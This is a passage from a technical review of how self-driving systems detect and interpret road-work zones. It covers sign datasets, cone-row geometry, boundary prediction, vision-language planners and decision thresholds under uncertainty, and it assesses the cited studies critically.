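The experiment also doesn't show that copying each region's designs is worth the effort, because Xie and colleagues didn't test whether simulated American devices help more on American roads than simulated German ones would. They acknowledge that their sign models follow the regulations and omit the many site-specific signs that appear in ROADWork.

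Simulated data also helped with planning. The team trained two systems that plan a path directly from sensor data, and tested them on replays of the motorway recordings. By day, the share of paths that would have hit a labelled object fell from 2.1% to 1.2% for one system and from 1.9% to 1.1% for the other. These are not crash rates, because the other vehicles in a replay cannot react to the planned path.

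### Signs from other countries

Traffic sign datasets are much larger. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, merged existing collections from around the world into one with 454 types of sign and 1.27 million images, some of them artificially altered copies. They used it to compare 19 models.

Their title promises a field experiment, but this was a 1.4 km drive on university roads that placed 34 signs on a map, and they give no accuracy for it. All the scores come from cropped images, in which the sign has already been found and fills the picture. The table compares ResNet-50, a conventional image classifier, with CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text before the team trained both on the signs:

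| Test | ResNet-50 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| All signs | 92.6% | 95.3% |
| Countries or datasets left out of training | 89.0% | 93.5% |
| Rarest types of sign | 83.8% | 92.9% |
| Crops smaller than 30 × 30 pixels | 87.7% | 93.1% |

For the second row, the team removed a country's images from the training data and then tested on that country's signs. ResNet-50 correctly recognised 84.6% of Polish signs and CLIP recognised 97.2%. On American signs, ResNet-50 scored 90.7% and CLIP scored 95.5%.

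These are good results, but they don't show that a model can interpret signs unlike those in its training data. Many countries follow the same international convention, so a model with no Polish training images has still learned from similar German, Belgian and Slovenian signs. The model also chooses from a fixed set of 454 sign types, so it would mislabel a town's home-made sign for a flooded underpass.

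Models performed much worse without training on signs. CLIP chose the right type 6.6% of the time, or 9.7% when given written descriptions of what each sign means. The best model without sign training reached 17.5% with descriptions. These general models are several years old, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. But they suggest caution about using a general image model in a vehicle without training it on signs, even if it performs well elsewhere.

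### Several messages on one board

Many temporary signs combine arrows, times, vehicle types and place names, and a model may recognise every element without having been trained on that combination. In *SignReasoner* (Wang, Lin and Zhao, 2026), a team at Huawei tested this on 195 complex Chinese signs, again in cropped images. They used vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text.

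Each model had to break a sign down into parts, each with one of four functions: directions, lane rules, notices or construction. For a lane sign, this meant listing the lanes from left to right with the permitted movements and any restrictions on vehicles or hours. The team scored the lists automatically, and people judged whether the models' prose descriptions were completely right.

Before special training, the best model got 63.6% of the lists of sign parts and 68.0% of the sign descriptions right. The team then trained two smaller models on 726 signs to describe each sign before listing its parts, and rewarded them according to how closely their lists matched the correct ones. Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 38.0% to 84.1% on lists and from 48.3% to 73.2% on descriptions. The other model also reached 84.1% on lists.

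That is a large gain from a few hundred examples, but an error rate of one sign in six would still be far too high for a vehicle that had to act on each reading. The method could suit site-specific signs because it teaches the parts of a message instead of whole signs. The results for construction signs are less clear. Qwen's score on their lists rose from 64.3% to 94.4%, but its score on their descriptions fell from 64.3% to 57.7%. The percentages suggest that the test contained fewer than 20 construction signs, so one or two signs could account for the fall. Wang and colleagues also note that their method relies on cropped images and covers only Chinese signs.

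### Getting more from scarce examples

Road works are rare in driving data, and unusual devices are rarer still. The simplest remedy is to search existing recordings for more examples. Ghosh and colleagues ran their trained detector over two public datasets and kept any image with at least three roadwork objects from two different classes that covered at least a tenth of the picture. In one dataset this found 411 images, and 85% of the selections were correct. Under the same rule, the detector Detic found 32 images, and 52% of its selections were correct. The search with their own detector also found road works in Europe and Asia, although it had been trained only on American ones.

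A search like this finds more examples of objects the detector already recognises. A chair placed over a pothole does not meet the rule because it is a single object and belongs to none of the classes. The team did not report how much the extra images improved detection.

Another remedy is to cut labelled objects out of some images and paste them into others, which gives rare objects more varied backgrounds. This raised AP from 17.6 to 25.0 for telling 49 kinds of sign apart. For the 15 broad classes, it added only half a point overall and lowered the score for small objects from 16.0 to 13.3. It made almost no difference on small signs. So pasting seems to help the detector tell signs apart when they are close enough to see well, but not to spot them earlier.

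For reading words, the team used its detector to find each sign, cut it out and enlarged it before passing it to a text reader. Doubling the size gave the best word accuracy:

| | Words correct, whole image | Words correct, enlarged crop |
|---|---|---|
| All signs | 56.0% | 60.5% |
| Small signs | 13.2% | 34.5% |

This change is easy to make and the gain on small signs is impressive, but the reader still got about two in three words wrong on those signs. Across all signs, it found 81% of the characters, up from 66%, but only 86% of the characters it reported were correct, down from 98%. A vehicle might do better with no reading than with a confident wrong one, so a developer would need to check which words the extra errors affect.

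Language can also help during training without slowing the vehicle down. CLIP's advantage on rare signs in the tests by Zhao and colleagues is some evidence of this, although the models also differed in other ways. Large models may be impractical to run on board. In the same tests, a VLM called LLaVA processed 8 images a second on a powerful graphics card, compared with 434 for ResNet-50.

*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026) transfers some of the knowledge in a larger vision-language model (VLM) to a small classifier. The VLM first describes each type of sign, for example as a red octagon that means stop. The classifier then learns to predict the right label and to produce image features close to those of the right description. The developer discards the text components after training, so the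 classifier runs as fast as before.

On a German dataset, the method raised one small network's accuracy on normal images from 96.0% to nearly 100%. The team's other tests all used deliberately altered signs. With shadows chosen to cause errors, the same network's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 73.9%. The description's content evidently mattered, because when the team substituted irrelevant text, accuracy with shadows fell by 6.4 points instead of rising.

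MohajerAnsari and colleagues stuck paper strips on a real speed limit sign and photographed it from four distances. Four ordinary classifiers got 6 of the 16 answers right, and four trained with the new method got 12 right. The result is encouraging, but it comes from four photographs of one sign, all taken from less than 5 metres away. The same training might also help with natural fading and dirt, since a description of shape and colour still partly fits a faded sign, but the team did not test this.

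### Which kinds of departure have a test?

Datasets of damaged signs exist mostly to help with maintenance. *Rethinking Infrastructure Inspection as Image Difference Classification* (2026) presents 970 pairs of images from National Highways, the English road authority. Each pair shows one sign undamaged and again at an inspection, with labels such as aged, dirty, vandalised, deformed, and tilted or fallen. *A VLM-Enhanced Framework for Comprehensive Traffic Sign Condition Assessment* (2026) uses 706 images of damaged signs and 647 of undamaged ones. Of the images of damaged signs, 300 are artificial, with effects such as fading and graffiti, and only 89 are photographs the team collected itself.

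*MFL-YOLO* (2023) trained a damage detector on 503 bent, worn, cracked or tilted signs. *No Need to Sacrifice Data Quality for Quantity* (2024) labelled signs in street images as rotated, blurry, dirty, damaged or in good condition. The acknowledgements in *Synset Signset Germany* (2025) thank the city of Karlsruhe for its help with a dataset of worn signs.

Developers could use these collections to measure how much damage reduces recognition accuracy, a question the driving benchmarks leave open. The National Highways pairs look especially useful because a developer could run a sign recogniser on both images of each pair and compare the results. The images come from maintenance records rather than a vehicle's cameras, so the result would be only a first estimate.

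None of the datasets labels a toppled cone, a torn drum or an improvised device. The evidence therefore covers the five kinds of departure very unevenly:

| Departure | Closest evidence | What has no test |
|---|---|---|
| Worn or dirty | Damaged-sign collections; a few misread signs in ROADWork | Accuracy by degree of damage; worn cones, drums and barricades |
| Misplaced, missing or left behind | Labels for tilted or fallen signs | Toppled cones, gaps in a row, leftover signs |
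| Local or foreign design | Comparisons between cities by Ghosh and colleagues and between countries by Zhao and colleagues | Foreign cones and barricades, and whole road works in a new country |
| Improvised | None | Chairs, branches, hand-lettered boards |
| Placed without authority | None | Genuine devices in the wrong hands |

The driving datasets offer only isolated examples of worn devices. In one ROADWork image, the text reader misread "Keep Right" on a dirty sign as "Keep Bight". Ghosh and colleagues list obscured and vandalised signs as a source of errors, and Xie and colleagues include damaged cones in their simulator, but neither study reports a separate score for these devices.

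ROADWork records whether each work zone appears active, which partly identifies leftover devices. About 80% of its images show active work zones. Researchers could use the rest to test whether a system wrongly treats idle equipment as a closure, but not all of these images show leftover devices, because a cone in a car park also counts as inactive. Better recognition alone can't identify devices placed without authority, since the devices themselves may be genuine.

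The evidence is weakest for improvised devices, which current methods of building datasets tend to leave out. Software that searches for cones will miss a street where the only device is a chair, and a fixed list of classes has no obvious label for the chair. Simulated data could make the problem worse. The WorkIng simulator scatters boxes, rubbish bags and other debris to check that detectors don't mistake them for equipment. A box in the road usually is rubbish, but a detector that has learned this well will also ignore a box that a resident has put over a broken drain cover.

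## How does a system work out what a group of devices means?

Even when a vehicle detects every cone on a road, another part of the system has to work out which lane is closed. It has to join the cones into a line, decide which side of the line is open to traffic, and reconcile the answer with the signs, the painted lines and the stored map. Waymo's cars may have failed at this step in May 2026, when seven of them drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction.

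### Thirteen cones across a lane

For speeds of 45 mph or more, the Federal Highway Administration gives the minimum length of a merging taper, in feet, as

L = W × S,

where W is the width of the closed lane in feet and S is the speed in mph. Closing a 12-foot lane on a 65 mph freeway therefore takes 12 × 65 = 780 feet (238 metres). Within the taper, the gap between cones in feet should not exceed the speed limit in mph. The cones can therefore stand up to 65 feet apart, and the crew needs at least 13 of them.

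At that spacing, each cone is only 1 foot (30 cm) further into the lane than the one before, and the row crosses the lane at an angle of less than one degree. In the Berlin mapping test, the measured positions of roadwork sites' corner points were off by 32 cm on average. With errors of that size, a system can't tell from two neighbouring cones whether the row is closing the lane or running alongside it. Six cones would make the angle clear, but they cover 325 feet (99 metres).

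City tapers are steeper. At 40 mph or less, the formula is L = W × S² ÷ 60, so closing the same lane at 30 mph takes 180 feet. The cones stand up to 30 feet apart, and at the full 30 feet each is 2 feet further into the lane than the last.

Beyond the taper, the row runs straight along the edge of the closed lane, and the gaps may be twice as long as in the taper, or 130 feet on the 65 mph freeway. If a passing truck knocks one cone away, the gap becomes 260 feet (79 metres). Ohio's quality scale rates a row with one missing device as marginal, not unacceptable, so a gap like this may stay for some time.

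A car can easily fit between cones spaced 130 or 260 feet apart. To cross the row without touching a cone, a car 16 feet long and 6.5 feet wide has to move about 8 feet sideways within the gap. At 65 mph, it has 1.2 seconds to do this in a 130-foot gap, which would be a brisk swerve, and 2.6 seconds in a 260-foot gap, which is about the pace of an ordinary lane change. A planner that checks only whether there is room will find enough, even though the path may be illegal or unsafe.

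### Joining the cones

Joining each cone to its nearest neighbour fails on a freeway. If a crew has closed the lanes on both sides of an open one, the nearest cone may be 12 feet away across the open lane, while the next cone in the same row is 130 feet ahead.

Shi and Rajkumar's 2021 work zone detector grouped objects with a convex hull, the shape of a rubber band stretched round a set of pegs. *WZPlanner* points out that a hull can enclose devices on both sides of the road, making an open corridor look blocked and producing a false closure.

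A better rule would group devices mainly by their distance along the road and allow longer gaps at higher speeds. Based on the manual's spacings, the maximum gap in feet could be four times the speed limit in mph, which is just enough to bridge one missing cone in a straight row. That gives 260 feet at 65 mph and 100 feet at 25 mph. Using 260 feet everywhere could join two unrelated jobs on a slow street, and using 100 feet everywhere would split a straight freeway row into single cones. Even the variable gap would split a row if two neighbouring cones were missing.

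Crews may also use drums or barricades, singly or in a cluster, to mark one hazard, such as a hole, rather than a boundary. Warning lights can help distinguish the two uses, because lights on a device that marks a single hazard must flash, while those on a row that guides traffic must burn steadily or flash in sequence along the taper. But the lights are optional, and many rows have none.

### Which side is closed?

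Cones and drums look the same from every direction, so the system has to infer the closed side from the shape of the row. A row that starts at the right-hand edge of the road and angles left closes the right-hand lane. The slope of the stripes on vertical panels and barricades shows the closed side more directly, but the stripes are only 4 or 6 inches wide. In the example camera used earlier for stopping distances, a 6-inch stripe 134 metres away is less than 2 pixels wide, so a vehicle at freeway speed can probably use the stripes only to confirm a decision it has already made.

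An arrow board is useful from much further away, since the largest type must be legible from a mile and the smallest from half a mile. The Federal Highway Administration requires 25 to 40 flashes a minute, so the lamps can be dark for up to 1.2 seconds at a time. A system that combines two or three seconds of video will detect the arrow while the vehicle still has most of that distance to travel.

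An arrow board in caution mode, which shows no arrow, is harder to interpret. Crews must use this mode both for shoulder work and when they close one lane of a two-lane, two-way road. The lane beside the board may therefore be open or closed, and a system that had learned to treat "no arrow" as "no closure" would be wrong on many country roads. The vehicle needs other evidence, such as a ONE LANE ROAD sign or a flagger, to tell whether the lane is closed.

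Signs can also change the meaning of a gap. When a road is closed to through traffic but residents still need access, crews usually leave part of it without barricades and must put up a sign about local use. A robotaxi may then drive through the gap if its passenger lives on that street, but not if it is taking a short cut. Whether the vehicle may enter depends on the barricades, the wording of the sign and the destination of the trip.

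### Cones against paint and map

Contractors usually leave the old lane lines in place on short jobs. When they remove the lines for longer jobs, the Federal Highway Administration does not accept black paint or sprayed asphalt as a substitute for removal. Removal can scar the road surface, and a scar may look like a line to a camera. A vehicle may therefore detect two sets of lines, or a single set that is wrong.

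Where paint cannot provide a clear path, the manual requires warning signs, channelising devices and delineation (such as reflective posts) to show the way. This implies that devices should normally outrank paint, and that both should outrank the stored map on temporary matters, since the map is usually the oldest of the three. The ranking needs exceptions, however. Thirteen cones in a taper should override a lane line, but one cone lying in the middle of a lane probably shouldn't, especially if the traffic ahead is driving past it normally. Working out whether a whole row of cones has been left behind from earlier work is a separate problem.

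*WZPlanner* describes an older type of solution, a rule-based system that members of Rajkumar's group at Carnegie Mellon University built in 2025. It switches between following the map, the painted lanes and the boundary of the work zone. Engineers can see which mode the vehicle was in and why, which helps when something goes wrong. But if the software doesn't recognise that a work zone has begun, it keeps following the map into the closed lane, however good its boundary-following mode is.

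### Predicting the boundary directly

The group's newer system, BoundaryFormer++, is a neural network that learns the boundary from examples. It takes a camera image, with or without lidar data, and produces curves for lane boundaries, work zone boundaries and up to two possible vehicle paths. Each curve is a set of points between 1.5 and 100 metres ahead. The network has separate slots for each kind of curve because an earlier version often misclassified work zone boundaries as lane boundaries.

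Most of the training data came from the driving simulator CARLA. An operator placed cones, barrels, fences and other devices along a simulated road, marked the boundaries and drove through once. Software then replayed the scene in different light and weather. This produced 149,478 simulated samples, and the team added 5,178 real ones.

The researchers counted a predicted curve as correct if it was within half a metre of the true one on average. They reported F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall:

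| Test | Lane boundaries | Work zone boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated towns used in training | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Simulated towns not used in training | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Real night-time sequence left out of training | 0.90 | 0.51 |

These results are from cameras alone; adding lidar made almost no difference in the simulator but raised the real work zone score to 0.55. The team had trained the network further on three other real sequences before the night-time test, so 0.51 doesn't measure how well the network would work on an entirely new kind of site.

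Part of the severe drop to 0.17 comes from low confidence rather than badly drawn curves. In one unfamiliar town, lowering the confidence threshold from 0.30 to 0.03 raised the score from 0.08 to 0.36 without changing any curve, because the higher threshold had filtered out many correct boundaries. A developer could lower the threshold before launching in a new city, but would first need labelled examples from that city to choose the new value.

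The team also let the system drive in the simulator and compared it with SimLingo, a much larger vision-language driving model. The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions:

| | BoundaryFormer++, camera and lidar | BoundaryFormer++, camera only | SimLingo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 64.4 | 63.0 | 59.3 |
| Average share of route completed | 87.0% | 87.3% | 74.0% |
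| Fully successful routes | 34.3% | 31.3% | 37.4% |
| Collisions on 211 routes | 47 | 45 | 71 |
| Time per frame | 11 ms | 10 ms | 727 ms |

BoundaryFormer++ is far faster than SimLingo and hit fewer things, but it doesn't clearly drive better. When the researchers grouped routes by road layout, the version with lidar had a driving score 5.0 points higher on average, but the difference is not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.9 to +13.0). SimLingo also completed more routes without a fault. The comparison isn't quite even, since SimLingo had no training on these work zones and BoundaryFormer++ had a separate lidar that slowed or stopped the car for obstacles in its path.

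The vehicle follows the predicted path, and the predicted boundary has little influence on where it goes. Within 25 metres of a detected work zone, the controller stops centring the car in the painted lane. The published description includes no check that the path stays on the correct side of the work zone boundary. If the network predicted a path through a gap in the cones, the lidar would detect no obstacle to make the car stop. A check that rejects any path crossing a predicted boundary would be easy to add, but with boundary scores as low as 0.17 in new places, it would often be missing or wrong.

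The tests don't cover freeways either. The car's normal speed was 8.9 m/s (20 mph). On a 65 mph freeway, 100 metres of a straight row contains only two or three cones.

### Tracking the phases of a work zone

*Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (Martinez-Sanchez, Maquiling and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a simpler task. It estimates whether the vehicle is outside a work zone, approaching one, inside it or leaving it, rather than drawing a boundary. It also reads any temporary speed limit.

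For each camera frame, a detector looks for four groups of cues: signs, channelising devices, work vehicles and workers. The software takes the highest confidence score in each group and averages the four. If this average is above 0.45, CLIP, the image-and-text model, measures how well the whole frame matches the phrase "active construction site". The software then combines the two scores, giving the detector's score 60% of the weight.

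Because single frames are unreliable, the system smooths the combined score over time:

new smoothed score = 0.3 × current score + 0.7 × previous smoothed score.

The system decides it has entered a work zone when the smoothed score rises above 0.70, and that it has left when the score falls below 0.45, so a brief gap between cones or a passing truck doesn't make it switch back and forth. If the current score jumps from 0 to 0.9 and stays there, the smoothed score passes 0.70 on the fifth frame, after about a third of a second. These additions reduced false alarms from 12.3 an hour with the detector alone to 4.2.

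The formula for the cues could miss improvised and emergency closures. If a fire crew closes a lane with cones alone, only one of the four cue groups can score, so the average can't exceed 0.25. That is too low to trigger the comparison with the phrase, let alone reach 0.70. The actual software may weight the groups differently, but a method that depends on several kinds of evidence will tend to miss closures that provide only one.

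On 490 video sequences from ROADWork, the system detected 96.5% of the periods spent inside a work zone, counting any overlap with the true period as a detection. Precision was 68.7%, so nearly a third of the periods it reported were false. It was much worse at finding where zones begin and end. Predicted and true periods overlapped by 47% for "inside" but only 11% for "approaching" and 9% for "exiting". Its reported entry times were off by 4.7 seconds on average. At 65 mph a vehicle covers about 450 feet in that time, more than half of the 780-foot taper.

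The vehicle also can't work out which lane is closed from the phase alone, because a car in the open lane and a car in the closed lane beside it are both inside the work zone. The method is better suited to deciding when to slow down, which was also part of Waymo's June remedy. A false alarm in that case delays the vehicle but rarely causes danger.

The system read the speed limit less reliably than it detected the zone. In 35 minutes of the team's own recordings, it read 21 of 39 speed limit signs, misread none and raised one false alarm. The vehicle also passed seven electronic message boards. The system got the right limit from the three that the camera captured clearly, but nothing dependable from the other four. Rain and poor light blurred some images. In others, parts of the letters were missing because the board's lamps flicker faster than the eye can see and the camera records an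 image row by row.

### Asking a vision-language model for a path

A VLM could in principle read the signs, work out what the cones are for and propose a path, all at once. Liao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning*, tested three general models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL) and three built for driving (DriveLM, SimLingo and RoboTron-Drive) on scenes from ROADWork. They compared the path each model predicted for the vehicle with the path the human driver took.

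The models failed in 68.0% of cases. When failures were counted by scenario instead, the rate ranged from 70% for GPT-4o to 82% for SimLingo.

ROADWork has no accurate depth measurements, so the researchers measured errors in image pixels. They counted a case as a failure if the predicted path was on average more than 50 pixels from the driven path and its last point was more than 100 pixels away. They counted a scenario as a failure if more than half of its cases failed.

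A limit in pixels is strict close to the vehicle and lenient far away. Suppose two lanes remain open and the driver took the left one. A plan that takes the right lane may be just as safe, but it would probably fail, because a neighbouring lane 30 metres ahead is about 200 pixels away in the example camera's image. At 100 metres the neighbouring lane is only about 60 pixels away, so a plan that drifted into a closed lane at that distance could pass.

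The predicted paths hit an object about 9% of the time on average, far less often than they failed. The remaining failures must include some paths that differed harmlessly from the driver's and some that entered closed lanes without hitting anything. The score doesn't separate the two, although only the paths into closed lanes would matter to a road crew. A fairer test would accept any path that stays within the open lanes, but someone would have to label those lanes in every scene.

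### Eight failure patterns and a library of fixes

To find out what the failures had in common, Liao and colleagues represented each failed scene as a graph linking the vehicle to nearby objects, with labels such as "to the left of" and "very near". Software sorted the graphs into ten clusters, which people then checked and merged into eight patterns.

The team's remedy, REACT-Drive, builds a library of programs from failed scenes. For each scene, a VLM receives the image and the path the driver took. It fills in a few rules, such as which side to pass on and whether to return to the original lane, and writes a short program that blocks off the closed area and picks a destination. The system checks that the destination is on or near the drivable road and close to where the driver went, and if it isn't, the VLM tries again. The program goes into the library once it passes or the VLM runs out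 of attempts. On the road, the vehicle looks up the most similar stored scene and runs its program. If no stored scene is similar enough, the VLM has to plan the path without a stored program.

The table shows the eight patterns, the rules that go with them, and the average error at the last point of the path in pixels:

| Pattern | Rules | Six models | REACT-Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many drums or cones on the pavement beside the road | Keep to the lane centre | 318 | 122 |
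| Dead end | Turn to avoid the work zone | 550 | 110 |
| Large work vehicles in the way | Go round, keep to the lane centre | 238 | 118 |
| Borrowing another lane to pass | Go round, then return to the original lane | 326 | 38 |
| Lane shift across the work zone | Cross, then return to the centre line | 392 | 146 |
| Overreaction to signs | Follow the sign, then return to the centre line | 308 | 83 |
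| Speeding up at the exit | Follow the car in front, keep to the lane centre | 329 | 69 |
| Turning through the work zone | Cross, keep to the lane centre | 514 | 127 |

Several of these are errors in interpreting the devices rather than detecting them. Cones on a pavement don't close the road, and a model that swerves away from them has probably detected them. The dead end produced the largest errors, perhaps because the only correct response is to leave the route.

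REACT-Drive reduced the error in every pattern and took 0.58 seconds per scene, compared with 17.9 seconds for a fine-tuned VLM. But its average errors, 54.7 pixels along the path and 101.6 at the end, are still just above the study's limits for failure. It is also unclear which model produced these errors, because one table lists them for Qwen2.5-VL, while another lists them for GPT-4o and shows errors of 86.5 and 124.7 for Qwen2.5-VL. If the second table is right, the improvement for Qwen2.5-VL is smaller than the paper's claimed threefold reduction.

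The library's coverage matters more for nonstandard devices. In one experiment, the researchers tested scenes of turning through a work zone with a library that held only other patterns. The final error was 703 pixels with one pattern in the library and 275 with seven, more than twice the 127 that REACT-Drive achieved with the full library. A closure made of kitchen chairs would presumably resemble the stored scenes even less than these turns did. The researchers also tested REACT-Drive on 100 images they collected at 15 other work zones, and its errors were close to those on ROADWork. They never let it control a vehicle because they considered that too dangerous.

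### Training a model to give reasons

In *WorkDrive*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that vision-language models can recognise cones but don't connect them to the right decision, because they have learned to explain driving in terms of traffic lights, pedestrians and permanent lanes. The team, from Peking University and the carmaker Xiaomi, therefore trained a model on explanations that refer to the devices in the scene.

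An automated process generates the explanations. Detection software first lists the objects in each ROADWork frame and marks those in the vehicle's path. A large VLM then labels what the driver did, such as merging left, using video that includes the next few frames. To identify the causes, it receives only the current and earlier frames, so its explanation can't rely on something the driver hadn't yet seen. It then writes a sentence giving the decision and the reason, and a separate check discards weak examples.

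The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a fairly small model, in stages, adding the explanations and then a stated steering intention such as "steer left". In the last stage they used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers and a reward favours the better ones. The reward depended only on whether the answer had the right format and whether the path matched the stated intention.

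| Model | Average path error (pixels) | Paths that hit an object |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no special training | 16.1 | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no special training | 19.4 | 21.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, no special training | 18.1 | 19.0% |
| Trained on driven paths only | 12.1 | 14.7% |
| With explanations | 11.9 | 12.3% |
| With explanations and steering intention | 11.0 | 11.5% |
| With reinforcement learning as well | 10.7 | 7.0% |

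Most of the reduction in path error came from training on the driven paths. The explanations alone reduced the error by only 0.2 pixels. They had a larger effect on collisions, where reinforcement learning helped most. The gain is useful, but the planned paths still hit something in 7% of test frames, so the system is far from ready to drive unsupervised.

By the end of training, the model's path always matched its stated intention. This shows that the model is consistent, not that it is correct, because a model that output "go straight" and drove straight into a closed lane would receive the full reward. The explanations are limited in a similar way because they justify what one driver did, and another driver might have had good reasons to do something else.

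The pixel errors are much smaller than those in the 2025 study, but the two sets of results aren't comparable because WorkDrive's models received the vehicle's recent path as a starting point and the test scenes differed. Jiang and colleagues could not test REACT-Drive themselves because its developers had not released the code. Newer models have since superseded the general ones in both studies, so the results are weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would perform in the same scenes. They are better evidence about the effect of training, since an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 14,000 relevant examples outperformed much larger models that had none.

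### The same scene in another country

A system can interpret every device correctly by American rules and still be wrong elsewhere, as with the yellow lines at German road works. *GEODRIVE-BENCH* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) tests whether VLMs can adjust their answers to the country. It has 5,053 multiple-choice questions about driving scenes in China, India, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The models have to infer the country from clues such as number plates and signs.

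The researchers give the example of turning right at a red light, which is often legal in China and the United States but generally illegal in Japan, Singapore and the United Kingdom. The light and the junction can look much the same in each country, so a detector would identify the same objects even though the correct action differs.

The Japanese stop sign, a red triangle pointing down, caused particular trouble. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model, answered 97.0% of the American perception questions correctly but only 16.4% of the Japanese ones. When the researchers added the relevant Japanese rule to the question, the score rose to 82.4%. Evidently the model could already detect the sign but didn't associate it with stopping. Some improvement was expected, because the rules came from the same handbook the researchers had used to write the questions, but a gain of 66 points is hard to explain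 otherwise.

Telling the models to reason step by step didn't solve the problem and often made their answers worse. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reproduce the answers it gave when it had the rules raised its overall score without the rules from 57.9% to 75.7%.

The benchmark covers general traffic rules and has no separate score for work zones. Ma and colleagues tested only small models with public weights. Some questions are also easy to guess. One model answered 49% correctly without the image and 61% with it.

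Unlike the models in this test, a real vehicle can use satellite positioning to identify which country it is in, so its developer can supply the local rules instead of relying on the model to infer them. But when the researchers supplied a rule that didn't fit the scene, the untrained models' accuracy dropped noticeably, because they tended to follow the rule without checking it against the image.

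## What should the vehicle do when it cannot tell what a device means?

Even with its sensors, its map and the local rules, a vehicle may not know whether the road ahead is closed. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that developers generally program automated vehicles to stop and ask for remote assistance when they are unsure. But stopping on an open road is also an error. Whether to risk it depends on how likely a closure is and how much harm that error would do compared with driving into a closed road.

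### Weighing a missed closure against a false one

Let p be the probability that the road is closed. A vehicle that drives on is wrong only if the road is closed, so its expected cost is p × C_missed, where C_missed is the cost of a missed closure. A vehicle that treats the road as closed has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. Treating the road as closed is therefore the cheaper choice when

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_missed).

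If missing a closure is 100 times as harmful as mistaking an open road for a closed one, the vehicle should turn away when the probability of a closure exceeds 1 ÷ 101, or about 1%. It should therefore turn away even from a road that is 98% likely to be open.

The ratio of 100 and the figures that follow are only illustrations. Suppose that one stretch of road in 1,000 is closed. The starting probability, or prior, is then 0.1%, which is odds of 1 to 999. The vehicle multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio of whatever it detects, which is how many times more often that evidence appears on closed roads than on open ones.

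A single tipped cone is weak evidence that the road is closed, because cones fall off trucks and roll away from old jobs. With a likelihood ratio of 3, the odds of a closure become 3 to 999 and the probability about 0.3%, so the vehicle should drive on with care. A row of cones might have a ratio of 50, which makes the probability 50 ÷ 1,049, or about 4.8%, and the vehicle should treat the road as closed. It would be wrong about 20 times out of 21, which is tolerable only if each false closure does little harm.

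The answer changes quickly with the assumptions. If a missed closure is only 10 times as bad as a false one, the threshold is 9.1% and the vehicle should drive past the row of cones. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold falls just below the prior of 0.1%, and the vehicle would treat every road as closed before detecting anything. The prior matters just as much. It might be 5% on a freeway where the vehicle's operator knows of planned night work, and even one tipped cone would then raise the probability of a closure to about 14%.

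Developers don't always set thresholds according to how serious each kind of error is. Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues chose the thresholds for their work zone detector by searching for the best F1 score on 406 videos, with a limit of five false alarms an hour. F1 weights precision and recall equally, so it can't account for one kind of error being a hundred times as serious as the other. Using F1 is defensible for a system that only adjusts speed, but less so for one that decides whether to enter a lane.

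### Where the calculation can mislead

It is better to estimate one likelihood ratio for a whole arrangement of cones than to multiply a separate ratio for each cone. One crew puts out the whole row, or one truck drops the whole stack, so the cones are not independent evidence and each one after the first adds much less. If the software applied a ratio of 3 to each of the 13 cones in a freeway taper, the odds of a closure would rise by a factor of 3¹³, or about 1.6 million, and the software would treat a closure as almost certain. A single ratio for the arrangement can be much higher for a taper across the lane than for 13 cones in a heap on the verge. Repeated camera frames of the same object are not independent evidence either.

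The harm from each kind of mistake also varies with speed. Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues cite figures showing that a pedestrian or road worker hit at 40 mph has about a 20% chance of surviving, compared with about 90% at 20 mph. The chance of death is eight times as high at 40 mph. If a ratio of 100 were right at 20 mph and depended only on such deaths, it would be 800 at 40 mph. The threshold would fall to about 0.12%, and one tipped cone would be enough to turn the vehicle away. The ratio might be far lower with nobody behind the cones, but a vehicle often can't tell that from a distance. Speed also makes some false closures more dangerous, since hard braking in fast traffic can cause a rear-end collision.

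### Can the vehicle trust its own probabilities?

The method assumes that the software is calibrated, meaning that when it reports a 1% chance of a closure, about one such road in 100 is closed. In a calibrated detector, about 80% of detections with a score of 0.8 are correct. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains that calibration often breaks down when conditions differ from those in the training data. The detector may become overconfident or underconfident, and the error can vary with the class and size of the object.

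Raw scores can be unreliable even before conditions change. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) describes an image classifier whose scores were too close to 0 and 1. The usual fix is to compare the scores with how often the model was right on images with known answers, then fit a curve that converts each score into that frequency.

*Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) reports that this repair works in conditions like those in the images used to fit the curve, but doesn't adapt to new ones. The paper's method also uses the detector's internal description of each object to check how common similar objects were in the data, and adjusts the confidence accordingly. It outperformed the standard repairs on a camera-based and a lidar-based detector, in both familiar and changed conditions. A chair in the road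 would presumably count as an uncommon object, so the approach looks promising for improvised devices.

However, better calibration doesn't restore lost detections. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews two experiments. In one, a detector used on unfamiliar data erred mostly by missing objects. In the other, recalibration improved the scores in fog, but the detector still located objects less accurately. Recalibration can't correct the score of a cone that the detector never finds, and the planner never receives a cone that scores below the detector's cut-off.

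Small errors also matter near a threshold of 1%. If the software estimates a 0.5% chance of a closure when the true chance is 2%, an error of only 1.5 percentage points makes the vehicle drive on when it should turn away. To catch this, a developer could collect 1,000 situations that the software scored at 0.5% and check whether about 5 or about 20 were closures. The developer may be able to find that many situations involving fallen cones, but probably not chairs placed over potholes.

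### Options between driving on and stopping

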